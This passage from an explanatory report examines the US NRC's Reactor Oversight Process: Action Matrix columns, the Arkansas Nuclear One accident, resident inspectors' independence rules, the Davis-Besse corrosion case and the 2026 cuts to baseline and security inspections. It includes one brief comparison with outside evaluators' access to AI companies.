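Once the NRC has decided a finding's colour, it also backdates the finding to the start of the quarter in which inspectors told the company about the apparent violation. A plant can therefore enter Column 4 because two Yellow findings overlapped, even if the first was closed before the NRC graded the second.

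A plant cannot leave Column 4 until the company completes the actions in its Confirmatory Action Letter, even if no coloured results remain open. The plant then moves to the column that matches its remaining results, which can be Column 1. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC can keep senior officials involved and carry out up to 200 hours of extra inspection. According to Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight*, the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts moved directly from Column 4 to Column 1 after thousands of hours of reviews and inspections over two years. The move came shortly before the plant's planned retirement.

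### Arkansas Nuclear One

Entergy also operates Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant in Russellville, Arkansas. On 31 March 2013, while Unit 1 was shut for refuelling, workers were moving the 525-ton stator (the stationary part of the main generator) out of the turbine building when the temporary lifting assembly collapsed. The stator fell, killing one person and injuring eight others, the NRC later reported. The accident cut off Unit 1's outside power, and both of its emergency diesel generators started automatically. Unit 2 shut itself down, according to Entergy's *Arkansas Nuclear One Plans for Unit 2 Restart*.

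The NRC traced the accident to a failure to follow a required procedure. In March 2014 it proposed a Red finding for Unit 1 and a Yellow for Unit 2. On 23 June, almost 15 months after the accident, it rated both findings Yellow in *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014). The agency defined Yellow at the time as "substantial" safety significance, but it now uses "moderate".

The change from one Red finding to one Yellow put Unit 1 in Column 3 instead of Column 4. But in January 2015 the NRC issued each unit another Yellow finding over gaps in flood protection, and on 4 March it moved the plant to Column 4.

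The 95003 inspection followed, and on 17 June 2016 the NRC issued a Confirmatory Action Letter based on Entergy's recovery plan. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2018) records that inspectors were still checking Entergy's commitments in December 2017. Inspectors also had to repeat a 95001 inspection, the type used for White results, at Unit 2. They finished it on 15 March 2018, according to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2* (2018). The plant returned to Column 1 that summer, its site vice-president told Arkansas Business.

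The plant took more than five years to return to normal oversight after the accident, and it spent over three of those years in Column 4. The matrix was slow at the start because the NRC had to settle each colour before acting on it, although the agency sent a special inspection team after the accident without waiting for a colour. The 2026 entry rules would also have put the units in Column 4, since each had two Yellows and the changes affect only Whites.

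### Cross-cutting issues

Most findings are Green and never move a plant out of Column 1, but the NRC still looks for patterns in them. When a finding's cause lies in one of three areas, inspectors record which one: human performance, the company's ability to find and fix problems, or the safety-conscious work environment. Until May 2026 they had to choose among 23 narrower "aspects", which could take a lot of time.

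Twice a year, the regional office counts the findings from the whole site over the previous 12 months. Twenty findings about human performance, or 12 about identifying and fixing problems, count as a "theme". For the work environment, the NRC looks back 18 months, and one finding is enough if it affected more than one person. An NRC letter warning that workers may be afraid to speak up is also enough. If the same theme appears in three assessments in a row, or normally four for the work environment, the NRC opens a cross-cutting issue.

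A cross-cutting issue doesn't change the plant's column, but the NRC can ask the company to respond in writing or at a public meeting, and can request a safety-culture assessment. If the issue continues, senior officials may take it to the company's board of directors.

The NRC opened only two cross-cutting issues in the decade before the 2025 paper. Plants passed the thresholds for a theme 18 times in that period, and would have done so 89 times under the criteria that applied before 2015. Some inspectors considered the programme ineffective because the thresholds were too high. But an earlier NRC review found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have been a precursor to core damage within the next year. This is good evidence that the count is worth keeping, though it doesn't prove that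 the weaknesses behind a theme caused the decline.

The new screening of minor issues will probably make these thresholds harder to reach, because fewer lapses will count as findings. The Commission has told staff to re-examine the thresholds or find another objective test. Wright wanted objective ways to evaluate safety culture, but Nieh warned against looking for them because the agency has few specialists in behavioural science.

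### Exceptions to the table

Senior officials can choose a stronger or weaker response than the Action Matrix requires. The regional office writes a memorandum explaining what the matrix requires, what it wants to do instead and why. The director of the NRC's reactor office has to agree, and the executive director for operations then makes the decision and informs the Commission. The NRC publishes the signed memorandum. Under the 2026 chapter, a deviation should change the NRC's response but not the plant's column.

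The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations*, last updated in March 2021, lists 23 deviations from 2002 to 2015. Judging by the published reasons, 17 added oversight and six reduced or delayed it. Indian Point in New York accounts for six of the 23, four of them partly because of contaminated groundwater. Salem and Hope Creek, neighbouring plants in New Jersey, received extra oversight because of serious problems with their safety-conscious work environment, and Seabrook in New Hampshire received it because a chemical reaction was damaging the concrete. In each case officials thought the plant needed more attention than its Action Matrix column provided for.

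Waterford, in Louisiana, had the opposite problem in 2006. A Red indicator called for Column 4 and a full 95003 inspection, but a risk evaluation rated the danger Green, and the NRC treated the plant as if it were in Column 1. In 2015, Monticello, in Minnesota, was due to enter Column 4 because a new security finding had extended its run of poor results. But inspectors had just closed its Yellow finding and saw no sign of wider trouble, and the executive director put the plant in Column 2 instead.

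The fixed table is still a large improvement on the Watch List. An owner with two Yellows now knows what will follow, and a well-connected company would find it hard to get a lighter response without leaving a public record. But the deviations show that the table only covers problems to which the NRC can assign a colour. It can also leave out dishonesty, because a violation that is wilful or obstructs the regulator is handled under the separate enforcement policy and doesn't affect the plant's column unless there is also an underlying performance deficiency.

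The table also doesn't settle every case. The NRC relies on judgement for Column 5 and for most of its options in Column 4. Entry to Column 4 can be unclear too. The current criteria no longer mention a cornerstone that stays degraded for a long time, but the instructions for quarterly reviews still provide for moving a plant to Column 4 after more than five quarters. An owner with a single Yellow open for six quarters can't be sure which rule applies.

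Published exceptions are probably the best remedy for a rigid table, because outsiders can read the reasons and disagree with them. But they only help if officials are willing to use them, and the NRC lists none after Monticello. If a plant receives five White results next year, it will stay in Column 2 under the rules, and a tougher response will probably depend on a regional office writing a memorandum to justify an exception.

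## What do resident inspectors do, and what keeps them independent?

Resident inspectors do much of the baseline inspection, so a plant's column in the Action Matrix often depends on what they notice. Over years at one plant, they learn how it works, but they can also grow attached to the people who run it. Many of the NRC's rules for residents are meant to prevent that attachment while preserving their knowledge of the plant.

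The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began posting inspectors to plants in June 1974, in a trial that ran until October 1976. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC formally adopted the practice in 1977 and sent 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors.

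### A day at the plant

A resident inspector usually starts the morning in the control room, checking the operators' logs, the alarms and a list of out-of-service equipment. The resident then attends the plant's status meeting, where managers go through the day's work and any problems from the night. The resident also reads new entries in the corrective action programme.

These checks help the resident decide what to inspect. Suppose a crew is about to take apart one of the plant's two emergency generators for maintenance. For the next few days the plant will depend on the other one, so the resident walks along its fuel, cooling and electrical lines to check that the valves and switches are in the right positions. This walk can reveal faults like the misplaced fuel valve in the earlier example. When the crew finishes, the resident may watch them test the reassembled generator.

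Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter in force since 1 July, inspectors should prioritize watching work and its results over reviewing procedures and records. They see only a small part of what happens at a plant, so they choose the equipment and jobs that matter most to risk instead of sampling at random. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the share of inspected jobs that went wrong isn't a reliable estimate of the share across the whole plant.

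At least one inspector should be on site every working day, and no gap should last more than three consecutive working days. Residents and visiting inspectors together must also spend at least 50 hours a year on site at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times the company can't easily predict. That minimum is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 5,600 such hours in a year. Residents keep working when Congress fails to fund the government, but any grading of findings that needs much help from the regional office has to wait.

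When something goes wrong, residents normally do most of the initial inspection. After a routine reactor shutdown, an inspector checks whether any safety equipment failed at the same time. For a more serious event, the NRC estimates how likely severe fuel damage was, given what had already happened. Unlike a finding's colour, this estimate doesn't depend on whether the company was at fault. Managers use the estimate to decide whether the residents need help, which can range from a small regional team to a full investigation set up by the executive director for operations.

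Residents also see many lapses too small to count as findings. They report each one to the company, which has to track it, but the NRC forbids them to keep a running tally. The NRC added this ban to the chapter in November 2005, in response to an audit by its Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Inspectors may still include minor lapses in a twice-yearly review of trends at the plant. That review is one of the few places where a resident can document a pattern of minor lapses, so it matters more now that the 2026 screening rules class more lapses as minor.

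### Residents and regional teams

Residents know one plant well, while inspectors from the regional offices bring expertise in subjects such as engineering and radiation protection. Before a visit, the regional inspectors ask the senior resident about conditions at the plant, and the senior resident can suggest what to look at. The regional inspectors also brief the senior resident before presenting their results to the company.

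The NRC tells the company before a regional team inspects, unless a warning could defeat the inspection's purpose, but resident inspectors can inspect without notice.

In the June 2025 version of the chapter, the NRC told teams to plan the second week of a two-week inspection as fully remote. A year later, it again made working at the plant the norm for the second week, though a manager can still let the team finish remotely.

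Sites with one or two reactors have two residents, and sites with three reactors have three. The NRC can add more, for example where a site's reactors have different designs. With two residents, one can be away for training or leave while the other continues daily inspections. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* claims that no other country requires at least two full-time residents at every operating plant.

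When King and his staff planned the 2026 cut in inspection hours, they treated two residents per site as a fixed assumption. They valued daily observation, a quick response to events and the chance to catch problems early. The assumption covers only today's large reactors, and the NRC has not yet decided whether the next generation of plants will need residents.

Fewer hours of baseline inspection might have left residents without enough work, so King's staff proposed moving a small amount of inspection work to them from the regional offices. When schedules allow, residents will join the inspections of engineering, emergency preparedness, security and operator training. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) predicts that regional inspections, which need more travel and staff, will become less frequent as a result.

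This is probably efficient, but it means fewer visits from people who don't see the plant's managers every day. Crowell defended the team inspection of corrective action programmes partly because inspectors from outside the plant could be more objective. As the regional offices do less, the NRC depends more on the residents' independence.

### Access without control

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the company to provide resident inspectors with rent-free office space (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*). According to an archived NRC copy of the regulation, the office must be convenient to the plant and have heating, air conditioning and cleaning, and nobody outside should be able to see or hear what happens in it. That privacy matters when a worker wants to talk to an inspector without a manager finding out.

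The company must also give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation protection and personal safety. Regional inspectors whom the NRC has identified as likely to visit have the same right. This wording is a useful reference point for AI because the access that AI companies give outside evaluators is also often compared with that of their own employees.

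Employees and contractors at a power reactor may not tell others that an inspector has arrived or is present unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, a guard at the gate could phone the control room, and staff could change their behaviour before the inspector got there.

Residents don't run the plant and can't order anyone to run it differently. If they see unsafe work, they must make every reasonable attempt to stop it, which in practice means telling the company's staff at once. The operators still decide what to do with the equipment. Residents must not let a dangerous mistake continue in order to collect evidence for a penalty.

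If the company refuses to act, the resident reports to the regional office, and more senior officials decide how to respond. The Commission holds the power to issue binding orders, including shutdown orders, under 10 CFR 2.202 and has delegated it to senior officials such as the executive director for operations. A resident's influence therefore depends on how quickly those officials will listen and act.

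Inspectors also must not become the company's advisers. They can say whether an action meets NRC requirements, but they may not suggest how to improve a draft document or describe how another company handles the same problem. They may not recommend a consultant either, except when there is an immediate danger and NRC managers approve. Without these limits, an inspector might later have to judge work based on their own advice.

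These limits can look wasteful because an inspector may know a good solution but have to keep quiet about it. However, NRC managers can approve putting a company in touch with another that has solved a similar problem.

### How long can an inspector stay?

Regulatory capture is a regulator's tendency to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Even without bribery, a resident who has worked beside the same managers for years may start to accept their explanations too readily, or hesitate to write a finding that will embarrass them.

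The NRC protects residents' independence most directly by limiting how long they can stay at one plant. Under a 1998 policy, the limit was seven years, and promotion from resident to senior resident doesn't restart the count. A former resident can normally return to the same plant only after four years in other posts. Even then, the regional head has to consider whether the person can be objective and whether the plant's senior managers have changed since.

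On 16 September 2025 the Commission raised the limit to ten years because the NRC was struggling to fill resident posts. Hanson (2025), then a commissioner, supported the change in *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*. He explained that having to move at least every seven years made it hard to recruit and keep residents. He also suggested accepting applicants with physical science degrees as well as engineers, without weakening the training.

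The longer limit gives an inspector three more years to become too comfortable. But an empty post is also a safety problem, and a resident who has just arrived may miss things that an experienced one would catch. The Commission asked its staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment. The NRC couldn't tell from recruitment figures alone whether inspectors had become more lenient. It would have to compare what long-serving and newer residents find at similar plants.

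To make handovers smoother, the agency also now lets a replacement start up to 12 months before the current resident or senior resident leaves. Until 2026, the limit for senior residents was six months.

### Money, friendships and supervision

The NRC's ethics rules, in 5 CFR 5801, bar many of its staff, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in companies that hold reactor licences. A federal criminal law also forbids government employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest.

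Friendships are harder to regulate. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a manual chapter from March 2025, applies a general standard to personal and working relationships. Inspectors must treat the company and its employees without partiality or antagonism, and managers judge this from an inspector's pattern of behaviour.

Most of the checking falls to managers in the regional office. A resident's manager should:

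- talk to the residents at each site several times a week
- visit one of the sites in their charge every quarter
- watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable
- record a judgement of the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review

On these visits the manager tours the plant, talks to the company's staff, and compares what they see with what the resident has reported. The manager considers whether the resident checks the company's claims independently, interprets facts without bias, and gives a balanced account of the plant. More senior regional officials should visit each site at least once every two years.

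Residents also have to spend at least one week a year inspecting another plant. This may remind them that practices they now consider normal aren't normal everywhere. A week is short, though, and the NRC doesn't limit how long someone can work as a resident, as long as they keep moving between plants and performing acceptably.

Regional supervision can't correct a habit that the whole region shares. A manager who reads the rules the same way as the rest of the office is unlikely to notice that an inspector is too strict or too lenient. One example is the gap between regions in the number of Green findings, which GAO examined in a September 2013 report.

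NRC managers also ask the plant's managers for feedback on the agency's work. The NRC's *Change Notice 25-004* (2025) traces this practice to a Commission instruction of December 1991. The feedback can reveal inspectors who are rude, careless or wrong, though NRC managers have to check a complaint before acting on it. But a company has much more reason to complain about a strict inspector than about a lenient one, so if the NRC relied heavily on this feedback, it would learn more about antagonism than about capture.

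### Filling the posts

The NRC's Inspector General surveyed residents for an audit published in March 2014. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, 88 per cent said they had good continuity in their posts and weren't inappropriately sent away from their plants for long periods. The auditors concluded that residents generally had enough support to do their jobs, although some found help from headquarters and the regions inconsistent. In 2016 the NRC responded by telling regional managers to give residents regular opportunities to ask for support.

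The Inspector General's earlier audit, which led to the ban on counting minor lapses, also covered inspectors' qualifications and unfinished inspections. In July 2005 the NRC gave managers more guidance on matching inspectors to work they were qualified to do, and told regions to track postponed inspections. A region can still report its baseline programme as complete with up to three inspection procedures unfinished, as long as no plant has more than one.

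More recent agency-wide figures suggest that staffing has become harder. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported a turnover rate of 7.4 per cent at the NRC, with a third of employees already eligible to retire. At a meeting in June 2025, NRC staff said they expected about 10.8 per cent of employees to leave that fiscal year, more than in previous years. The agency had hired 105 people since the year began, about 172 fewer than in 2024, and a hiring freeze allowed only limited exceptions. It was advertising three vacancies, one of them for a senior resident.

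In March 2026, Crowell described the agency's attrition as historically high. He warned that short courses can't easily turn other employees into inspectors or licensing specialists. If he is right, the NRC could still assign two residents to every site but lose much of the experience that makes them useful.

### When workers raise concerns

An inspector can't watch every job, so the NRC also depends on what the plant's workers tell it. Under 10 CFR 19.15, a worker can speak privately to an inspector about a possible violation during an inspection, and an inspector can ask to speak privately with workers. Workers can also bypass the resident inspectors by contacting the regional office or calling an NRC hotline.

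The NRC calls such a report an allegation, meaning an unconfirmed claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy. Staff decide whether the claim falls within the agency's authority and how to check it, which may mean an inspection, an investigation or a request for information from the company. They try to protect the worker's identity but can't guarantee it. At a small workplace, a manager may be able to guess who made a complaint from its details.

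Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids companies and their contractors from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. If a company fires someone for talking to the NRC, the agency can fine the company or act against its licence. The worker has to seek a personal remedy from the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days, and the department can order reinstatement and back pay. The regulation also bars terms in employment contracts and settlements that discourage workers from giving information to the NRC.

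A frightened worker may stay silent even if protection is available afterward, so the NRC also looks for a safety-conscious work environment. Under the NRC's assessment rules, a company must review a concern promptly, give it the right priority, resolve it, and tell both the person who raised it and other employees what happened. Employees who never hear back may stop reporting problems even if nobody threatens them.

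The NRC's enforcement office gives regional staff any significant insights from allegations when they prepare each plant's annual review. The number of allegations is difficult to interpret by itself. A plant with very few may fix problems before workers feel the need to call the NRC, or its workers may be too afraid to call.

Crowell accepted that residents might take over the work environment reviews that visiting teams used to do. Residents have many more chances to talk to workers and notice a change in mood. But workers who think a resident is too friendly with management may not confide in him or her, so they still need a way to reach NRC staff outside the plant.

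## How well has the process worked, and why was inspection cut in 2026?

In March 2002, less than two years after the ROP began, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The water that cools this kind of reactor contains boric acid. Some of this water had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten away the surrounding steel. The discovery surprised both the NRC and the industry, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons from the event.

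The ROP's indicator for leaks turns White only when leakage exceeds half the plant's limit. A slow leak can stay below that level for years and still destroy the metal around it. None of the other indicators measures the condition of the reactor's lid.

Inspectors could have filled the gap if they had recognised the problem, but the NRC had already judged this kind of corrosion unlikely. In 1993 it agreed with the industry's conclusion that plants would detect leaking nozzles before the lid corroded badly, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. An inspector who saw signs of a leak in 2001 would have had an official reason not to worry much about the lid.

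An NRC task force concluded that the Davis-Besse event was preventable. It blamed the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, for not giving safety problems enough attention, and FirstEnergy, the industry and the NRC for not following up on what had happened at other plants. It also found that the NRC had assessed the plant without using information it already had. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors, like every other operating site, so the NRC probably had more trouble understanding the evidence than getting access to it.

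Senior officials also missed a chance to have the plant inspected. According to *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, the NRC dropped an order that would have shut the plant for safety inspections under a 2001 bulletin.

After the discovery, the NRC rated the case Red and set up a special oversight panel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002, and senior managers endorsed all but two that November (dates from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). The NRC also reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant, and was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems behind the corrosion. The 2006 revision of the ROP gave safety culture more weight.

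### Twenty-five years of results

Davis-Besse is one case, and it can't tell us how many faults the ROP caught in time. For the whole fleet, the best evidence is in the paper that King and his staff sent to the Commission in February 2026, known as SECY-26-0014. King compares four measures over time:

| Measure, per year | Periods | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors | 2000 to 2024 | down about 60% |
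| Sudden reactor shutdowns | first five years of the ROP, and since 2020 | down by roughly half |
| Findings worse than Green | 2000–2014, and since 2015 | down about 70% |
| Indicators worse than Green | 2000–2014, and 2015–2024 | down 86% |

A precursor is an event, or a period when important equipment was degraded, that the NRC judges could have led towards core damage. Precursors and shutdowns are the most trustworthy measures, because the NRC has kept its criteria for precursors fairly constant since 2000 and a shutdown leaves little room for interpretation. They show a real improvement, despite a slight rise in shutdowns in 2023 and 2024.

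The fall in findings worse than Green is harder to interpret. King attributes much of it to modifications that made plants safer, so that each equipment failure now adds less risk. In the earlier example, the misplaced fuel valve added about 4 in a million to the risk of core damage and was rated White. Suppose the plant has since bought a portable generator that works nine times out of ten when both of the others fail. The same mistake, left for the same 30 days, would now add about 0.4 in a million and be rated Green, even though the mechanic and the company were no more careful.

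These figures can't show that the ROP caused the improvement, because the NRC moved every commercial plant to the new process on the same day, leaving none under the old system for comparison. Performance was also improving before 2000, as GAO found in 1997. Since then, companies have improved their maintenance and removed many single faults that could shut down a reactor. They also added backup equipment after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* gives this equipment as one reason for the fleet's lower risk. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses plants and recommends improvements.

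The mix of plants has also changed. Since 2000, 13 reactors have closed and four have started or restarted. King reports that the trends look essentially the same when calculated per operating reactor, but this adjustment doesn't account for which reactors closed. Some had been among the worst performers, so closing them improved the average even without any change at the remaining plants. Still, 13 closures in a fleet of about a hundred are too few to explain falls of this size.

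### What the columns show about individual plants

Lochbaum's figures in Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) give each reactor's average column in the Action Matrix from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023. The average for all 106 reactors is 1.22. Each quarter outside Column 1 counts as 2 or more in that average, so reactors must have spent at least 78 per cent of the time in Column 1 on average.

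The trouble was concentrated at relatively few plants. Eleven reactors averaged more than 1.5, and the worst, Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, averaged 2.28. Three of the bottom six (Fort Calhoun, Kewaunee and Pilgrim) have closed. Reactors that share a site often have similar averages. The two at Arkansas Nuclear One have 1.56 and 1.49, and the three at Palo Verde in Arizona range from 1.39 to 1.51. This may be because the columns partly reflect how a company runs its site, although some events also affect every reactor there at once.

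Davis-Besse is fourth from the bottom, tied with two others at 1.76. Only five of the 93 quarters in the period ended before 2002, so nearly all of its average comes from the time after workers found the cavity, and its low rank doesn't show that the ROP succeeded there. The columns are a good record of where the NRC found trouble. To test whether they predict it, someone would have to compare a plant's column with what happened there in the following years.

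### An indicator that is almost always Green

According to King, every indicator that was worse than Green in the ten years to 2024 involved a sudden disturbance at the plant, such as an unplanned shutdown. The indicators for emergency drills, radiation and leaks of cooling water apparently stayed Green at every plant for a decade.

Such an indicator is useless for ranking plants by colour, but it still has some value. Companies report the number as well as the colour, so the NRC can see a plant's success rate in drills fall from 98 to 91 per cent while the indicator stays Green. A White result also stands out more when it is rare. And companies may be doing well partly because they have to report the number. The Green results alone do not show how much standards would slip if the NRC stopped requiring those reports.

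The thresholds are out of date for the current fleet because the NRC based several of them on how plants performed in the 1990s. In 2025 the staff began a complete revision of the indicators. As in the 1999 design, they hoped better indicators would let the NRC cut some inspections. Industry representatives replied that the NRC already had access to enough plant data, and the staff dropped the revision and went straight to cutting inspections. Crowell called this "a missed opportunity". The staff still intended to review indicators one at a time from January 2026.

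### What the number of findings measures

Green findings are the most plentiful data the ROP produces and the least reliable for judging safety over time, because their number depends on the plants, how many hours inspectors spend looking, and what each inspector thinks is worth writing down.

The gap between regions made this obvious, and GAO urged the NRC in a 2013 report to analyse it. The gap narrowed after the 2015 training, which suggests that much of it came from the inspectors, though plants also differ between regions. The NRC also changed its examples of minor issues in 2019, which King gives as another reason for shifts in the count. His staff therefore put less weight on Green findings than on the four measures above when they argued for the cuts.

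The pandemic then provided a rough experiment in reducing inspection. Findings reached their low point in 2020, when the NRC couldn't inspect normally, and rose again as inspection recovered. Inspectors found fewer problems in 2020 because they couldn't inspect as much, so the low count isn't evidence that reactors were safer that year.

A similar problem will complicate the figures for 2025, when Congress failed to fund the government for part of the autumn, causing a shutdown. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports a red rating on the NRC's own measure of whether it had completed the baseline inspections, and attributes the rating to the shutdown. The NRC completed 162 security inspections that year, down from 180 in 2024.

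The NRC will face this problem again when it evaluates the 2026 cuts. Inspectors will spend fewer hours at each plant, and under the revised screening criteria they will record fewer of the lapses they see. The number of findings will therefore almost certainly fall, whatever happens to safety. The NRC will learn more about safety from shutdowns and equipment failures, which become known whether or not an inspector is looking.

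### The 38 per cent cut

King's plan reduces the annual baseline at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 hours to 1,245:

| Area | Hours before | Hours under the staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicator checks, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |

Part of the cut began on 1 July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of a number in the middle of the range. The rest comes from merging procedures and doing some of them less often. For example, resident inspectors will look at flood protection while checking equipment or preparations for bad weather, instead of following a separate procedure. The NRC will do several emergency-preparedness inspections every two years instead of every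 year. It also merged the separate check of companies' indicator data into other inspections.

Each site keeps its two resident inspectors, but their own baseline work falls by 232 hours a year. They will help with regional inspections and act as a reserve when a plant gets into trouble. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, worried that this would overload them and asked for training in the new subjects, which the Commission agreed to.

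When the Commission approved the plan on 25 March, it made two larger changes. One was to keep the team inspection of corrective action programmes, which the staff had wanted to abolish. The staff had pointed out that the procedure for these programmes produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other, but that only 12 were White and the team inspection had found none of those 12. Crowell answered that the team's job is to check whether the company's system for catching serious faults works, not to find the faults itself. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, wanted to keep the team for its "fresh perspective".

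Engineering inspections look for hidden design faults and ageing equipment. They averaged 280 hours a year, and the NRC staff proposed replacing them with one 175-hour inspection a year. Commissioners Marzano and Crowell wanted to keep an annual inspection at least until the NRC had reviewed the new version. In its memorandum, the Commission instead adopted the chairman's recommendation of one inspection every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year.

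The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the total cut in baseline inspection hours as 38 per cent. But the engineering decision removes about 117 more hours a year than the staff planned. The retained team inspection restores only 35 of them, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by Obadina and Siwy of the NRC staff. If the rest of the plan is unchanged, the baseline falls to about 1,163 hours, a cut of roughly 42 per cent.

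The Commission also cancelled a review of the existing engineering inspections, due after January 2027, and replaced it with a review two years after the new inspections begin. Because each site will be inspected once every three years, about a third of the sites may not have had a new inspection by then.

### Who runs the mock attacks?

The security cuts were the most contentious. The NRC's companion paper, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0015, 2026), proposed replacing eight of the 11 security procedures with two. One would take residents 16 hours a year, and the other would take regional security specialists 64 hours. Total security hours would fall by 41 to 48 per cent, depending on who designs the "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach and disable the equipment that keeps the reactor safe.

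Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants in these exercises, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer, but reversed the decision after members of its own staff took their objections to the press. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself with the NRC watching, and the NRC was moving towards that arrangement until the attacks of September 2001. In 2005 Congress made the exercises a legal requirement. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year.

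Under a compromise proposed by King's staff, the NRC would choose the targets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and a company could write the detailed scenario for NRC approval. A failed exercise would no longer count as a finding, but the company would still have to correct the weaknesses the exercise exposed. The staff thought that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged both sides to argue about winning, and that simulated combat could distort the results.

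The commissioners went further in early April. Under their decision on security, the NRC will lead one exercise per plant in the current three-year cycle and inspect another run by the company. After that, it will only observe one company-run exercise. It will also move away from supplying the attackers and the laser equipment that registers hits. Lyman notes that the staff's paper had not offered this option.

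Jeremy Groom, acting head of the NRC's reactor office, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that the NRC would still choose the target and that companies' knowledge of their own buildings would make the mock attacks more realistic. Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), compared the future exercises to professional wrestling.

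The law requires the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include these exercises at least every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. It doesn't specify who must run the exercise, so the NRC may have a legal argument. The conflict of interest is harder to deal with, because a company that supplies both the defenders and the attackers has a reason to prefer a weak attack. The staff's plan at least gave the NRC approval over each scenario. The Commission has asked for a plan for the later system by June 2028.

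Removing the labels also means the NRC's annual security report to Congress will no longer include formal outcomes. Outsiders therefore won't be able to see the failure rate, which was the simplest evidence of whether the exercises were hard enough.

### Pressure on the NRC

Two instructions from outside the NRC led to the cuts. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2024, required the NRC to find ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency, in Executive Order 14300, to revise the ROP and its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks".

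The order also requires the NRC to review all of its rules and guidance, and more than 25 new rulemakings are under way as a result, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The White House Office of Management and Budget can now review and approve reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to issue on its own authority, CNN's Nilsen reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*. Lyman told her that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, said that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. She pointed to Fukushima, where Japan's regulators had let the operator largely police itself. An NRC spokesman did not comment on the agency's independence.

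Those statements are stronger than the record of the inspection decisions supports. The commissioners still published their disagreements, and they rejected the staff's plan to abolish the team inspection. Congress had asked for savings before Trump took office. The NRC's manuals set out most of the ROP, and the Commission can change them without issuing a rule, so White House review of rules doesn't explain these cuts.

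But the order did set the direction of the NRC's review, and the staff's paper lists reducing regulatory burden as the first advantage of the new baseline. The Commission cut engineering inspections and mock attacks further than its own experts had recommended. White House control over rules could also affect future oversight, because inspectors can only enforce existing requirements. A regulator under those conditions may be right to cut inspection, but the public has less reason to trust its judgment.

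The Commission also told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes this shift as consistent with Trump's order. It reminded Crowell uncomfortably of the NRC before the Three Mile Island accident. Investigators of the accident had concluded that the agency was too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to the ones already running.

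### Do good results justify less inspection?

The NRC argues that it can cut inspection hours because plants perform much better than they did in 2000, while the hours have barely changed. Weaver makes this case most directly. Groom told staff that security, radiation and emergency inspections take a lot of time and "don't yield a lot of findings" because companies now manage those subjects well.

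This argument has some merit. The NRC has a limited number of inspectors, and an hour they spend confirming that a well-run programme is still well run is an hour they can't spend elsewhere. Some procedures did overlap. Even an NRC employee who was worried about the cuts told Nilsen that they probably wouldn't lead to another major accident.

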